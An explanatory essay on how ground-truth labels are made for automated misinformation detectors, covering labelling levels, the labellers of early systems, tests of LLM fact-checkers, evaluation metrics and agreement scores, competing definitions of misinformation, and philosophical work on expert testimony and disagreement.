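# Ground-truth labels and the validity of automated misinformation detectors

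## What is a ground-truth label, and what does a misinformation detector do with it?

A misinformation detector is software that sorts claims, posts, articles or whole publishers into categories such as true, false and misleading. Social media platforms turned to these detectors because their users post far more than human moderators can check. A detector may be a classifier trained on thousands of labelled examples or a general-purpose language model instructed to judge a claim.

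A ground-truth label is the category recorded for an item in a dataset. The builders of a detector treat it as the correct answer, though it can be wrong. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) gives the label "refuted" to the claim that calling an ambulance in Japan normally costs money, because ambulance users there pay nothing. The labeller, who decides which label is right, may be a fact-checker, a researcher, a paid crowd worker, a rating company, a state body or another model.

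### How builders make a detector

A group of social scientists and data scientists documented the making of one detector over about eight months in *Addressing contingency in algorithmic (mis)information classification* (Domínguez Hernández, Owen and colleagues, 2023). The sequence they describe is typical of the field.

The builders start from a definition of misinformation, which influences their later choices. Those who have deliberate deception in mind may look for signs of it in writing style, while those who care about effects may look at how fast a post spreads and how people reply to it. Next they collect items, usually from sources where data is plentiful and easy to get, and obtain a label for each. Many teams use verdicts, the ratings that fact-checking organisations publish on their own scales, and convert them into two or three categories.

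Before training, the builders set aside part of the dataset, often a tenth or a fifth. For each remaining example, the program produces an output, compares it with the label and changes its internal settings to reduce the mismatch, repeating this many times. The builders then run the trained program on the held-out part and count how often its output equals the label. If they are satisfied with the result, a platform may use the detector to remove posts, rank them lower, attach warnings or pass them to human fact-checkers.

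The held-out items are new to the classifier, but their labels usually come from the same labellers, who applied the same definition. If those labellers tended to mark sarcastic posts as false, the classifier would learn to do the same, and those predictions would be scored as correct in the test. As Domínguez Hernández and colleagues point out, a perfect score means that the model has predicted every label the fact-checkers gave.

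Builders who prompt a language model may skip any training of their own and use labels only to test the detector. But in their survey of 75 datasets, *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation*, Thibault, Curtis and colleagues (2025) warn that much of the test data may already have been in the text the language model was trained on.

In *Machine Learning, Misinformation, and Citizen Science*, the philosopher Adrian Yee starts the sequence earlier, with the intuitive judgements that journalists, citizens, researchers and officials already hold about what is misinformation. Developers choose a small, usually unrepresentative subset of these judgements and turn it into labels. If the detector's outputs look wrong, they can revise particular labels or the concept of misinformation itself. Yee complains that researchers have closely studied the training, testing and use of detectors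 but neglected the choice of whose judgements to start with.

### Claims, articles and publishers

Labellers work at three levels, which Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2024), in *Yesterday's News*, set out in order of fineness:

- **Claim.** An expert checks a single statement, often a sentence or two lifted from a speech or a post.
- **Article.** An expert judges the overall truthfulness of a whole document, which may contain many claims.
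- **Publisher.** An expert rates an outlet on its record of factual reporting and its apparent intentions, and everything the outlet publishes inherits the rating.

Claim labels are the most precise and take the most work to produce. They separate a statement from its context and tend to leave out opinion and speculation, which can't be verified but make up much of what people read online. Publisher-level labels take less work because there are far fewer outlets than articles, and the largest and most varied datasets use them. However, they can be wrong in individual cases, since a careless outlet can print accurate football results and a single article can contain twenty true statements and one blatant lie.

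Many datasets mix the levels. A team may check misinformation articles individually but fill the "true" half with unchecked articles from a few mainstream newspapers, or it may check one claim in an article and apply that label to the whole text. Verhoeven and colleagues warn that when a dataset draws on few publishers, a classifier can score well by recognising house style, regardless of whether the content is true.

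### Who supplied the labels in four early systems

Yee illustrates the choice of labellers with four systems built between about 2010 and 2021. The systems are dated, and two rely on Twitter as it was before its owner and name changed. They remain useful examples because their labellers include journalists, crowds, volunteers and a state agency. The original papers differ from Yee's summary in some important ways.

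Hoaxy, a platform from Indiana University, tracked how links to dubious stories and to fact-checks spread on Twitter around the 2016 US election. It identified misinformation by an article's publisher rather than by learning from examples. In *Anatomy of an online misinformation network*, Shao, Hui and colleagues (2018) merged several lists of misinformation sites compiled by journalistic and fact-checking organisations, starting with 69 sites and adding 50 later. They said they relied on these lists because nobody could check hundreds of thousands of articles individually. To test this approach, reviewers examined 50 articles from the listed sites, set aside six that made no factual claim, and could verify 27% of the rest. The others either contained misinformation or could not be verified, and the team counted both as misinformation. By that standard, the lists mislabelled about one in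 four of the articles that made factual claims.

In *Predicting information credibility in time-sensitive social media* (Castillo, Mendoza and Poblete, 2013), paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, rated English-language Twitter trends from an ordinary period. Yee mistakenly describes them as rating rumours that followed the Chilean earthquake of February 2010. Each worker saw ten tweets on a topic and judged how credible the topic was, and a label was kept only if five of seven workers agreed. The workers were not told to investigate, so they recorded an impression. The labels also depended on the design of the form: the researchers removed the option "likely to be true" after a trial in which nearly everyone chose it. The researchers avoided crowd workers for the Chilean tweets because they thought the task required Spanish and some knowledge of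 the disaster. Graduate students in Chile and the researchers themselves labelled those tweets instead.

In *Computer-assisted classification of contrarian claims about climate change*, Coan, Boussalis and colleagues (2021) first tried 60 undergraduates as labellers, but the students agreed with one another too poorly. The team replaced them with 30 volunteers from Skeptical Science, a website that publishes rebuttals of climate myths. At least three volunteers read each paragraph without knowing who had written it, and the majority answer became the label, with ties broken at random. Yee objects that the paper never justifies treating these volunteers as experts. The paper does cite the failed trial as a reason for wanting labellers who knew climate science, but it gives no reason for choosing this particular site. The team also had the test paragraphs labelled again to remove clear mistakes,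 which few others do.

Those labels record something narrower than "misinformation". Coan and colleagues noted which contrarian claim a paragraph made but did not judge whether the claim was true. Most of the claims on their list contradict mainstream science, but a few do not, such as the claim that carbon capture and storage is unproven. A later extension of the work, *Large language model reveals an increase in climate contrarian speech*, lists the inclusion of such mainstream claims as a limitation of the original scheme.

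Yee's Chinese example is a detector of fake images on Sina Weibo, a microblogging service. Its labels came from Weibo itself and from Xinhua, the official state news agency. An earlier paper from the same group, *Image Credibility Analysis with Effective Domain Transferred Deep Networks* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2016), shows what each contributed. For the fake half of the dataset, Weibo users reported suspicious posts and a committee of reputable users ruled on them. The real half came from Xinhua's system for spotting hot news. Xinhua did not judge the fakes, but its selection was treated as true. Xinhua was more closely involved in the system presented in *Real-Time News Certification System on Sina Weibo* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2015). News agencies' own lists of fake stories supplied 73 false events, and Xinhua supplied 73 true ones. Several of the developers worked at Xinhua, and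 its editors had been using the system for half a year.

### Testing language models that look for evidence

Most current research concerns systems that consult sources before they answer. These systems identify a claim, retrieve evidence and produce a verdict, a sequence that *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) traces back to early work in the field. The verdict is usually "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". Researchers commonly use general models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and Gemini families to produce it, as *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) documents.

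These tests depend on labels as much as the older ones do. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) compared nine systems on four datasets of web, biomedical and climate claims, counting how often each system's output matched the label. When they replaced the evidence each system had found with the evidence human labellers had marked as relevant, accuracy rose by 14 to 22 points, so much of the error came from finding evidence rather than judging the claims.

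If a claim comes from a fact-checking site, a detector that searches for evidence may find the page with the verdict on it, a problem that older classifiers did not have. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) gives the model the fact-checker's own article after another language model has deleted every sentence that reveals the verdict. This prevents copying, but the label and the evidence still have the same author, so the test measures whether a model draws the fact-checker's conclusion from material the fact-checker chose.

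Niwa and colleagues drew 1,913 claims from language models' answers to questions about rumours on Japanese social media, and had three professional labellers check each one from scratch, at about $7.50 a claim. The labellers could use only pages from a list of 1,397 approved web domains, from which two fact-checking sites had been removed, and every label includes the date at which it holds. When two other people relabelled 50 of the claims, all the labels matched for 94% of them. That figure slightly overstates how reliable the process is, because these two people were given the passage on which the original judgement relied and did not have to find it themselves.

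A language model also produces an explanation, but comparing its category with the label doesn't evaluate that explanation. Thibault and colleagues ran GPT-4 with web search on LIAR-New, a set of political claims, and had two experts read its reasoning in 100 cases where its answer differed from the label. The experts agreed that the reasoning was valid in 55 of them. In one of these, a fact-checker had rated a statement false because it came from a doctored video, but the text of the claim didn't mention the video.

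### Accuracy, precision, recall and macro F1

Four scores recur in this literature. The invented counts below, for a test set of 1,000 claims, are enough to define them.

| | Output: misinformation | Output: factual | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Label: misinformation** | 900 | 50 | 950 |
| **Label: factual** | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| **Total** | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

*Accuracy*, the share of all items on which output and label match, is (900 + 30) / 1,000, or 93%. *Precision*, the share of flagged items that are labelled misinformation, is 900 / 920, or 97.8%. *Recall*, the share of items labelled misinformation that the detector flagged, is 900 / 950, or 94.7%. A platform that deletes posts automatically will want high precision, since each false alarm wrongly deletes someone's post. One that sends flagged posts to human moderators can accept more false alarms in return for higher recall.

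The *F1 score* is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low whenever either of them is low. F1 is 96.3% for the misinformation category. For the factual category, precision is 30/80 and recall is 30/50, so F1 is only 46.2%. *Macro F1* is the plain average across categories, here 71.2%, and it gives the 50 factual claims as much weight as the 950 others.

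A detector that labels every claim "misinformation" would score 95% accuracy on these claims, two points better than the detector in the table, although it does not distinguish between claims at all. Its macro F1 would be only 48.7%, the average of 97.4% for the misinformation category and zero for the other. The proportions are realistic. About 95% of the claims in the dataset that Domínguez Hernández and colleagues describe carry the misinformation label, and the team reported F1 scores for that reason.

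The Chilean test set had the opposite imbalance, with 27 credible topics and three that were not. The classifier of Castillo and colleagues classified 27 of the 30 correctly, as many as it would have by calling every topic credible. In the comparison by Usmanova and colleagues, accuracy and macro F1 for the same system can differ by up to 20 points.

### Agreement between labellers

Inter-rater agreement is how often labellers give the same answer, and its simplest measure is a raw percentage. Suppose two people label the same 100 claims, and each marks 95 as misinformation and 5 as factual. If they both mark 91 of the claims as misinformation and one as factual, they agree on 92 of the 100 claims, or 92%.

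That sounds excellent, but two people who handed out labels at random in those proportions would agree nearly as often. Both would say "misinformation" with probability 0.95 × 0.95 and "factual" with probability 0.05 × 0.05, which adds up to 0.905. Cohen's *kappa* measures how far the labellers got beyond chance, as a share of how far they could have got:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.16

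A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The low kappa here reflects a real weakness, since each person thought five claims were factual but only one claim was on both lists. It also reflects how unevenly the claims were split between the two categories. If each person had used both categories equally often, 92% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.84.

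Krippendorff's *alpha* applies the same idea to disagreement. It is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It can be calculated for any number of labellers, even when some answers are missing, and on an ordered scale it can count "true" against "mostly true" as a smaller disagreement than "true" against "false". For the two people above, alpha is also 0.16.

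The students in the climate trial averaged a kappa of 0.19. Researchers sometimes also compute kappa between a detector and its labels. One of the classifiers that Castillo and colleagues trained to separate news from chat had a kappa of zero. It was correct 54.3% of the time, the same accuracy it would have had by labeling everything "chat."

Reliability is the extent to which labellers agree with one another, or with their own earlier labels, when they label the same items. Validity is the extent to which the labels measure what they are meant to measure. For example, thirty labellers who all mistake satire for deceit will agree perfectly, but their labels will not be valid.

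## What does it mean to label a claim misinformation?

Dataset makers need to define "misinformation" before they can check whether their labels are valid. Researchers have not agreed on a definition, and the word's academic meaning has changed several times. In *False memories to fake news*, Ruiz Iglesias, Benett and colleagues (2026) trace the word to the 1950s, when it appeared mostly in medicine, in titles such as "Combating Food Misinformation and Quackery". From the 1970s, the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus and others studied the "misinformation effect", in which a misleading detail alters someone's memory of an event, so that they remember a stop sign as a yield sign. This research became prominent during a panic about Satanic child abuse in the 1980s and 1990s, when US courts convicted innocent people.

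After 2016, misinformation research focused mainly on false statements on social media. The number of papers with "misinformation" in their database records rose from 118 in 2011 to 3,380 in 2023. Ruiz Iglesias and colleagues argue that the newer research adopted the older picture of a person exposed to a piece of false information. They found only a few citations from the newer work to the older, and they concede that the two groups may have chosen the same word independently, so the influence is less certain than the change in meaning. The comparison is still useful because researchers in a memory experiment know which detail is false, having planted it themselves, while someone who labels a social media post does not start with that knowledge.

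### Six definitions

At least six definitions are in use, and each requires different evidence.

| Misinformation is a claim or item that is... | What a labeller has to establish | An item that shows the difference |
|---|---|---|
| False | That the item makes a factual claim, and that the claim is untrue | A reliable newspaper's honest misprint of an election date counts, though it involves no deceit, fallacy or bad source |
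| False or misleading | What readers will conclude, and that this conclusion is untrue | An accurate headline that wrongly suggests a vaccine killed someone counts |
| Contrary to expert consensus | Who the relevant experts are, and what they agreed on at the time | Continental drift counts in the 1920s, when most geologists rejected it |
| Fallacious | What the argument is, and where its reasoning fails | "This week was hot, so the planet is warming" counts, though its conclusion is true |
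| From an unreliable source | That the publisher is on a list | A correct election result on a listed site counts |
| Intended to deceive | What the author believed and wanted | A relative's sincere post about a miracle cure for diabetes does not count |

Yee finds that nearly all scholarly definitions of misinformation include falsity. Research on detectors still largely treats the task as predicting whether content is true or false, according to *From Veracity to Diffusion* (2025).

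A definition of misinformation that adds "or misleading" to "false" also covers items that contain no false statement. Abbas, Chesterman and Putra (2026) use this wording in *Beyond Falsehoods 2026*, a review of 409 laws and policies. The labeller must then find out how an item affects readers as well as whether its statements are true. Uscinski, Littrell and Klofstad (2024) argue in *The importance of epistemology for the study of misinformation* that researchers who call an item misleading should demonstrate that it can mislead people. The researchers' own reactions are poor evidence, since someone who notices that an item is misleading has presumably not been misled by it.

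Dataset makers differ in how they label accurate content presented in a misleading context. *DariMis* (2026), a collection of Dari-language YouTube videos, labels such content "partly true" and reserves "misinformation" for videos whose main claim is false, fabricated or deliberately deceptive. Another team could merge the two categories and train quite a different detector on the same videos.

Health researchers often define misinformation by expert consensus. The National Academies' *Understanding and Addressing Misinformation About Science* (2025) extends the idea to science in general, and covers claims that an item implies as well as those it asserts. The standard is the weight of accepted scientific evidence at the time. Labellers therefore don't need to know whether a claim is ultimately true, but a correct claim can count as misinformation until the weight of evidence supports it.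 Kasisomayajula Viswanath, who chaired the committee responsible for the report, acknowledged in the Pulitzer Center's *A Field's Dilemmas* (2024) that an early version of the definition raised the hard questions of when scientists have reached a consensus and when it is legitimate to dissent from one.

A project's labels do not always match its stated definition of misinformation. Coan and colleagues define climate misinformation as claims shown to contain reasoning fallacies, but their labels record only which claim a paragraph makes.

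Defining misinformation by its source means labelling articles by their publisher, which gets some individual articles wrong. Ruiz Iglesias and colleagues object that this definition also misses anything posted without a link. They add that professional persuaders try not to lie. The Allied command in the Second World War advised its propagandists never to tell a lie that someone could discover. A labeller who checked competent propaganda for false statements might therefore find very few.

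Intent usually separates misinformation from disinformation. Wardle (2023), in *Misunderstanding Misinformation*, describes both as false or misleading claims, but people spread disinformation to cause harm and misinformation by mistake. Labellers can rarely tell from a post what its author believed. *PCoT* (2025), which presents a dataset and a detection method, starts from a European Union definition that requires a motive of profit or deception. It then puts honest errors in the same category, so the label no longer records the motive. Organised campaigns would be hard to label even if the labeller knew each author's intent. Kate Starbird, who studies election rumours, told the Pulitzer Center's reporter that such campaigns often amplify selected news items, most or all of which can be true. A label on any one of those items would miss the deception.

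### Satire, photographs, forecasts and vaccines

A satirical article contains many false sentences that its author doesn't expect anyone to believe. It isn't misinformation if the definition requires intent to deceive, but if the definition requires only falsity, the label depends on whether the labeller reads the article literally. In *Public Evaluations of Misinformation and Motives for Sharing It*, Osman (2024) asked people to describe misinformation in their own words, and some gave satire and parody as examples. The right label may also change as the article is shared. A screenshot that cuts off the name of the satirical site can deceive people who would have recognized the original as satire, yet the two look the same in a dataset that stores only the text.

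When a genuine photograph has a wrong caption, it can be unclear what to label. Suppose a picture of a flood in Spain circulates as a picture of a flood in Italy. Yee points out that a photograph is not a proposition, so it can't be literally true or false. But the photograph and caption together make a false factual claim. If the dataset contains only the picture, a detector that looks for signs of editing will correctly find none.

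Forecasts are harder to label. If someone writes in January that a vaccination campaign will collapse by June, nobody can verify it yet. *PCoT* has a "hard to say" category for content that labellers cannot verify. Under a definition by consensus, the forecast might still count as misinformation if nearly all experts expected the campaign to succeed, even if it later failed. A labeller can check the facts that the writer offers as support, but those are separate claims. By July, people can check whether the forecast came true, so a label without a date is of little use.

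The claim "COVID-19 vaccines are ineffective" is ambiguous. If it means that the vaccines do not reduce severe illness, it is false and contradicts the consensus. If it means that vaccinated people can still catch the virus, it is true, though many readers would take it in the first sense. Yee suggests a third reading, in which the speaker considers rare side effects bad enough to outweigh the benefits. A labeller who sees the sentence without the conversation around it has to guess which meaning the speaker intended.

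### The true headline and the Facebook study

In January 2021 the *Chicago Tribune* republished a story about Gregory Michael, a doctor who had died suddenly. The headline began "A 'healthy' doctor died two weeks after getting a COVID-19 vaccine" and added that the CDC, the US public health agency, was investigating. The headline was accurate, and the article explained that the authorities had not established a link between the vaccine and his death. According to the Pulitzer Center, the American Psychological Association called the headline a prime example of misinformation because its framing raised concern. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist who studies false beliefs, said he did not find it useful to call the story misinformation. In a 2023 survey of 150 misinformation experts, more than half agreed or tended to agree that clickbait headlines of this kind count as misinformation.

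The National Academies' definition does not settle whether the headline is misinformation. The headline implies that the vaccine was to blame, but the cause of this death was unknown when the headline appeared, so it is unclear whether the implied claim conflicted with accepted evidence.

Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand estimated how much such headlines mattered in a study published in *Science* in 2024. The MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) release explains their method:

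1. In randomised experiments, they showed thousands of people the headlines of 130 vaccine-related stories and measured the effect on people's intention to get vaccinated.
2. A separate group rated the headlines on qualities such as plausibility and political slant. Only one quality reliably predicted the effect on intentions, which was how strongly the headline suggested that the vaccine was bad for people's health.
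3. The team used crowd ratings and language-processing software to extend these results to 13,206 vaccine-related links that were popular on Facebook in the first three months of 2021.
4. They combined each link's predicted effect with the number of people who had seen it.

Links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation did more harm per person who saw them, but they received 8.7 million of the 2.7 billion views, or 0.3%. Averaged over US Facebook users, the flagged links lowered vaccination intentions by an estimated 0.05 percentage points, according to a summary by CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota. Unflagged links that cast doubt on the vaccine lowered intentions by 2.28 points, about 46 times as much. The headline about the doctor had 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged links combined.

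These are predictions about intentions, and they rest on experiments with 130 headlines. The estimate of up to 3 million additional vaccinations if users had not seen the unflagged content comes from an exploratory analysis. So few people saw the flagged links partly because Facebook had limited their spread, so the comparison doesn't show that false claims would do little harm if fact-checkers didn't flag them.

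It also doesn't show that all the unflagged links were misleading. MIT Sloan elsewhere describes the team's "vaccine-skeptical" category as stories that were not false but alluded to possible harm from the vaccine. A careful report about a rare blood clot would belong in that category, and it might discourage some people from getting vaccinated without giving them any false beliefs. To call the report misinformation, a labeller would need to know what readers wrongly concluded from it.

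Even with those reservations, the result is awkward for developers who use fact-checkers' flags as labels. A detector that matched the flags perfectly would have missed the content with by far the larger estimated effect. Members of the team later wrote in Scientific American that "fake news" in the narrow sense is only a very small part of what causes false beliefs.

### What the public means by the word

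Osman and colleagues (2022) surveyed 4,407 people in Russia, Turkey, the UK and the US for *People's understanding of the concept of misinformation*. The most widely accepted description, at 69%, was information "intentionally designed to mislead", which most researchers would call disinformation. However, 51% agreed that misinformation is unintentionally misleading, according to a University of Cambridge summary (2022). The two figures add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents must have accepted both descriptions. Osman's 2024 paper gives the figures as roughly 60% and 30% without explaining the change, and with those figures the two groups need not overlap.

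When asked about particular features, 49% of respondents associated misinformation with conclusions that exaggerate the facts, 49% with an incomplete picture, and 43% with opinion or rumour presented as fact. In Osman's later survey of 1,897 people in six countries, which did not use representative samples, 71% chose opinion presented as fact. By that standard, much ordinary political commentary would be misinformation.

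In the 2022 survey, 60% of respondents said they decide that something is misinformation when most scientific evidence indicates it is incorrect. This was the most common answer, while 48% relied on expert groups and 35% agreed with "it does not feel right to me".

### Yee's argument from values

Yee cites the 2022 survey in support of a broader argument, which can be set out in six steps:

1. To judge that an item is misinformation, people consider more than whether it is true. They also consider whether it misleads, what it leaves out and whether the omission matters.
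2. These further judgements depend on people's values and on their informational preferences, such as how much detail they want and which risks they care about.
3. Reasonable people and communities differ in those values and preferences, even where experts agree on the facts.
4. Misinformation is therefore a relative term, and an item counts as misinformation only in relation to the preferences and values of a person or community.
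5. A detector takes over the concept its labellers used, and a high score shows only that it reproduces their judgements.
6. A detector therefore needs *construct legitimacy* as well as good scores. This means that the concept of misinformation behind its labels must itself be justified.

The opening step is right about broad definitions, as the dispute over the doctor's headline shows. But Yee also takes the survey to show that truth may not even be the main component of the ordinary concept of misinformation. That reading is strained because the most popular test in the survey was whether scientific evidence shows a claim to be incorrect.

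Yee also argues that misinformation can't be defined as false information. Scientific models contain known errors, and most past theories turned out to be false, so that definition would count much of science as misinformation. But a scientist who reports an estimate with its margin of error isn't claiming that the estimate is exact. The failure of old theories is a good reason to be modest about current ones, but it gives us no reason to doubt that a fabricated story about the Pope endorsing Donald Trump is false.

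Another of Yee's examples is the theory that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, which many people called misinformation although the evidence did not settle the question. A labeller should have answered "not enough information". Those who answered "false" made a mistake by the ordinary standard of evidence, so the example is not a reason to replace that standard with a relative one.

The claim about values depends heavily on the vaccine example. Yee is right that someone who dreads a rare side effect can decide against vaccination without being inconsistent, but that fear doesn't change how much the vaccine reduces severe illness. Yee's climate example has a similar weakness. People's politics affect how fast they want to give up fossil fuels and whether they would call warming a catastrophe, but not how much the sea has risen.

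Values have a much stronger influence on judgements about what is misleading. The headline about the doctor did not mention how often apparently healthy people die suddenly without a recent vaccination. Whether that omission is serious depends on what readers want to know and what they will do with the information. Labellers who accept all the same facts could therefore reasonably disagree about whether the headline is misleading.

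The survey provides little evidence for Yee that communities differ much, since answers were broadly similar in all four countries and across levels of education. But respondents were describing what the word "misinformation" means, and they might have disagreed far more if Osman and colleagues had asked them to label actual posts.

The main objection is that values influence which claims fact-checkers examine but don't make the truth of each claim relative. Similarly, a hospital's priorities determine which diseases it screens for, but not whether a patient has one. An organisation that mostly checked one party's politicians would produce a lopsided dataset. That bias is a good reason to distrust general conclusions from the dataset, such as which party's supporters believe more falsehoods, even when every label is correct.

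Uscinski and colleagues share many of Yee's suspicions and warn that "misinformation" can come to mean whatever researchers find objectionable. But their remedy is more precise language. They recommend describing a claim as, for example, disputed by fact-checkers or contrary to a scientific consensus when that is all researchers have established. This advice makes sense only if there is a difference between a false claim and an unpopular one.

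A team can also avoid much of Yee's argument by labelling only clearly false factual claims. Uscinski and colleagues doubt that there are any, because they think nobody would believe an unambiguously false claim. But a claim can be clearly false once checked without being obviously false at first. A visitor to Japan may believe that an ambulance normally costs money there, and a labeller can establish that it doesn't.

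A narrow definition covers very little. The Pulitzer Center cites a 2020 study in which fabricated news made up 0.15% of Americans' daily media consumption. Such a definition would also exclude most of the unflagged vaccine stories on Facebook. Some legislators have come to rely less on judgements of truth. Abbas and colleagues find that earlier laws often prohibited "false information" in general, while newer ones increasingly deal with specific harms such as deepfakes and election interference, or with how platforms are run. Laws that require judging what is true are still among the most common.

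These objections weaken Yee's demand for construct legitimacy but don't defeat it. A team that chooses the narrow definition still has to justify it, and the justification depends on what the detector is for. The narrow definition is sensible for a platform that wants to delete fabricated stories automatically, where a mistake silences someone, but it would be a bad choice for a health agency that wants to know why people are refusing a vaccine.

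Yee's own test of legitimacy is little help in choosing among the six definitions. It requires only that a background theory of misinformation supports the concept, and theorists disagree so much that almost any of the six could pass. As a remedy, Yee proposes involving more of the public in labelling. That could help a team decide which omissions matter to readers, but it would not change whether a claim is true.

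## What entitles a labeller to call a claim false?

A team that labels only false factual claims still has to find out which claims are false. For a claim about a foreign budget, a virus or a war, labellers usually have to read what others have written and decide whom to believe.

The argument that labels are contestable starts from this position:

1. Labellers rarely observe the fact that a claim is about. They infer it from documents, data and other people's statements.
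2. To rely on a source, they must judge that whoever produced it is competent and honest, which often means judging who is an expert.
3. Competent people can judge this differently, even after reading the same material.
4. A label's authority therefore depends on the labeller's choice of sources, and someone who reasonably made a different choice need not accept the label.

On Yee's view, nobody can observe misinformation in a post. People see words and pictures and project a judgement of quality onto them, much as psychologists infer intelligence from test answers. The comparison suits a label such as "misleading" better than it suits "false". A post that says a standing bridge has collapsed is false whether or not anyone has judged it.

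The second step is unusually easy to see in the Japanese dataset of Niwa and colleagues, where labellers could use only web domains that someone had approved. A different list might have produced some different labels. Most teams are less open about their choice of sources. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues complain that technical papers on detectors rarely explain why their sources count as authoritative.

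The fourth step is harder to assess. Labels depend on a choice of sources, but this is a problem only if no choice is better than another, or if labellers cannot tell which is better.

### How a non-expert can assess experts

*Experts* (Goldman, 2001), the best-known philosophical treatment of this problem, concerns a novice who hears two experts contradict each other. The novice has no opinion on the subject worth relying on and can't become an expert before having to decide. Fact-checkers are often in this position, since the same person may check claims about interest rates and vaccines on the same day.

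Goldman defines an expert as someone who has many true beliefs about a subject, is much better than most people at avoiding false ones, and can use this knowledge to answer new questions. A reputation for expertise is not enough, so if this definition is right, labellers can be mistaken about who is an expert.

Much of what experts say is "esoteric", meaning that a novice can't tell whether it is true. Goldman considers five kinds of evidence that the novice can still use.

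A novice who can't check either expert's premises may still learn something from how they argue, such as when one answers every objection and the other never does. Goldman treats this as a sign of greater expertise, but one that needs careful handling, because a well-coached speaker can look just as well informed. The novice can also ask how many other experts agree with each side, and how other experts rate the two. Degrees and professional qualifications are ratings of this kind.

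Interests and biases are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of the studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A labeller can look up who funded a study without any training in oncology.

Track records may be the best evidence of expertise. A novice can't check an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse when it is made, but anyone can look up on the day and see whether it was right. Similarly, a novice who can't judge a mechanic's choice of repair can still see whether it fixes the car. After enough successes, the novice can infer that these experts know something special without learning what it is. The novice can then extend some trust to the people these experts have trained and the colleagues they vouch for.

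Goldman's conclusion is mixed, "a cause for neither elation nor gloom", because a novice can only occasionally find out the track records of the experts in a particular dispute. This is much harder in some subjects than in others. Election officials' counts and meteorologists' forecasts are soon tested in ways that outsiders can follow. An economist's claim that a tax cut caused a recovery may never be tested in this way, since nobody can observe the same economy without the tax cut.

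Applying these tests well also takes some knowledge. A novice may not recognise that a rebuttal misses the point or that an impressive-sounding institute is a front for a lobby group. The tests therefore can't guarantee that a labeller will pick the right expert. But they give labellers reasons to prefer some sources to others, and people who disagree with the result can inspect those reasons.

### When agreement counts as evidence

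Labellers who can't follow an argument are tempted to judge it by how many people agree with it. Goldman uses probability theory to show when this works, and the same reasoning applies to fact-checkers.

Suppose that fact-checker X calls a claim false. The strength of this evidence is a ratio:

P(X says "false" | the claim is false) / P(X says "false" | the claim is true)

Suppose X rejects 90% of false claims and 10% of true ones (the figures are invented). X is then 9 times as likely to reject a claim if it is false as if it is true (0.9 / 0.1). If a claim seemed equally likely to be true or false beforehand, X's rejection raises the probability that it is false to 90%.

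Now fact-checker Y rejects the claim as well. To include this evidence, multiply the first ratio by a second one:

P(Y says "false" | X says "false" and the claim is false) / P(Y says "false" | X says "false" and the claim is true)

Its size depends on how Y reached the verdict.

| What Y does | Second ratio | Combined ratio | Probability that the claim is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks the claim independently, as reliably as X | 0.9 / 0.1 = 9 | 81 | 98.8% |
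| Reads X's work critically, and endorses 95% of X's correct rejections and 50% of the mistaken ones | 0.95 / 0.5 = 1.9 | 17.1 | 94.5% |
| Repeats 80% of X's rejections, whether or not they are correct | 0.8 / 0.8 = 1 | 9 | 90% |

In the last row, Y's agreement adds no evidence, and neither would the agreement of a hundred more people like Y, whom Goldman compares to the slavish followers of a guru. Y's agreement adds evidence only if Y is more likely to agree when X is right than when X is wrong. As the middle row shows, this doesn't require Y to work in complete isolation from X. A small group of independent experts can therefore outweigh a larger group who all follow the same leader.

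Coady, in *When experts disagree*, argues that this principle about non-independent agreement is not true in general, and that Goldman's proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. One reason to doubt the principle is that choosing whom to follow can take skill. If a hundred virologists defer to the same colleague about bat viruses, a layperson learns that the colleague is probably good at the job, and so has more reason to trust the colleague. But the virologists' agreement still rests on one investigation.

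The calculation means that when two fact-checking organisations telephone the same professor, their verdicts provide less evidence than two independent checks would. A dataset that records only the verdicts doesn't show that the organisations shared a source, so the rate of agreement between fact-checkers is hard to interpret unless we know how they checked the claims.

### When equally competent people disagree

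Philosophers call people *epistemic peers* on a question if they are equally well informed about it and equally good at judging it. Suppose two such fact-checkers read the same budget documents, and one concludes that a minister's claim is false and the other that it is true. Neither can find a mistake in the other's work.

According to the conciliatory view, two labellers who disagree about the same documents should both become less confident. Each knows that one of them has made a mistake, and has no reason to blame the other apart from the reasoning in dispute. Defenders of the steadfast view reply that whoever read the documents correctly may go on believing the result, because the documents still support it. Others think the answer depends on how strong the original justification was. For example, someone who has just counted four people at a table needn't become less confident because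 a normally reliable friend says there are nine.

The conciliatory view seems to demand a lot of doubt, since able people disagree about most of politics and nearly all of philosophy. Justin (2025), in *More Hope for Conciliationism*, defends it against critics, one of whom had already written its "obituary". The study of disagreement is also fairly new, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it "a mere infant" compared with the encyclopedia's other topics. Dataset builders therefore have no settled rule for how much disagreement should lower their confidence in a label.

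Even if the conciliatory view is correct, it gives the argument for contestability less support than it needs. With the invented figures above, one peer's "false" and another's "true" cancel out, since 9 × 1/9 = 1, and the probability that the claim is false doesn't change. But if three independent checkers say "false" and an equally good fourth says "true", the combined ratio is 9 × 9 × 9 × 1/9 = 81. The claim is still 98.8% likely to be false, so a lone dissenter is a reason to be somewhat less confident in the label but not to abandon it.

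The view also applies only to peers. A commentator who hasn't read the budget is not the peer of someone who has, though deciding who is a peer raises Goldman's problem again. Disagreement affects only what people are justified in believing, since the minister's claim was already true or false before anyone checked it.

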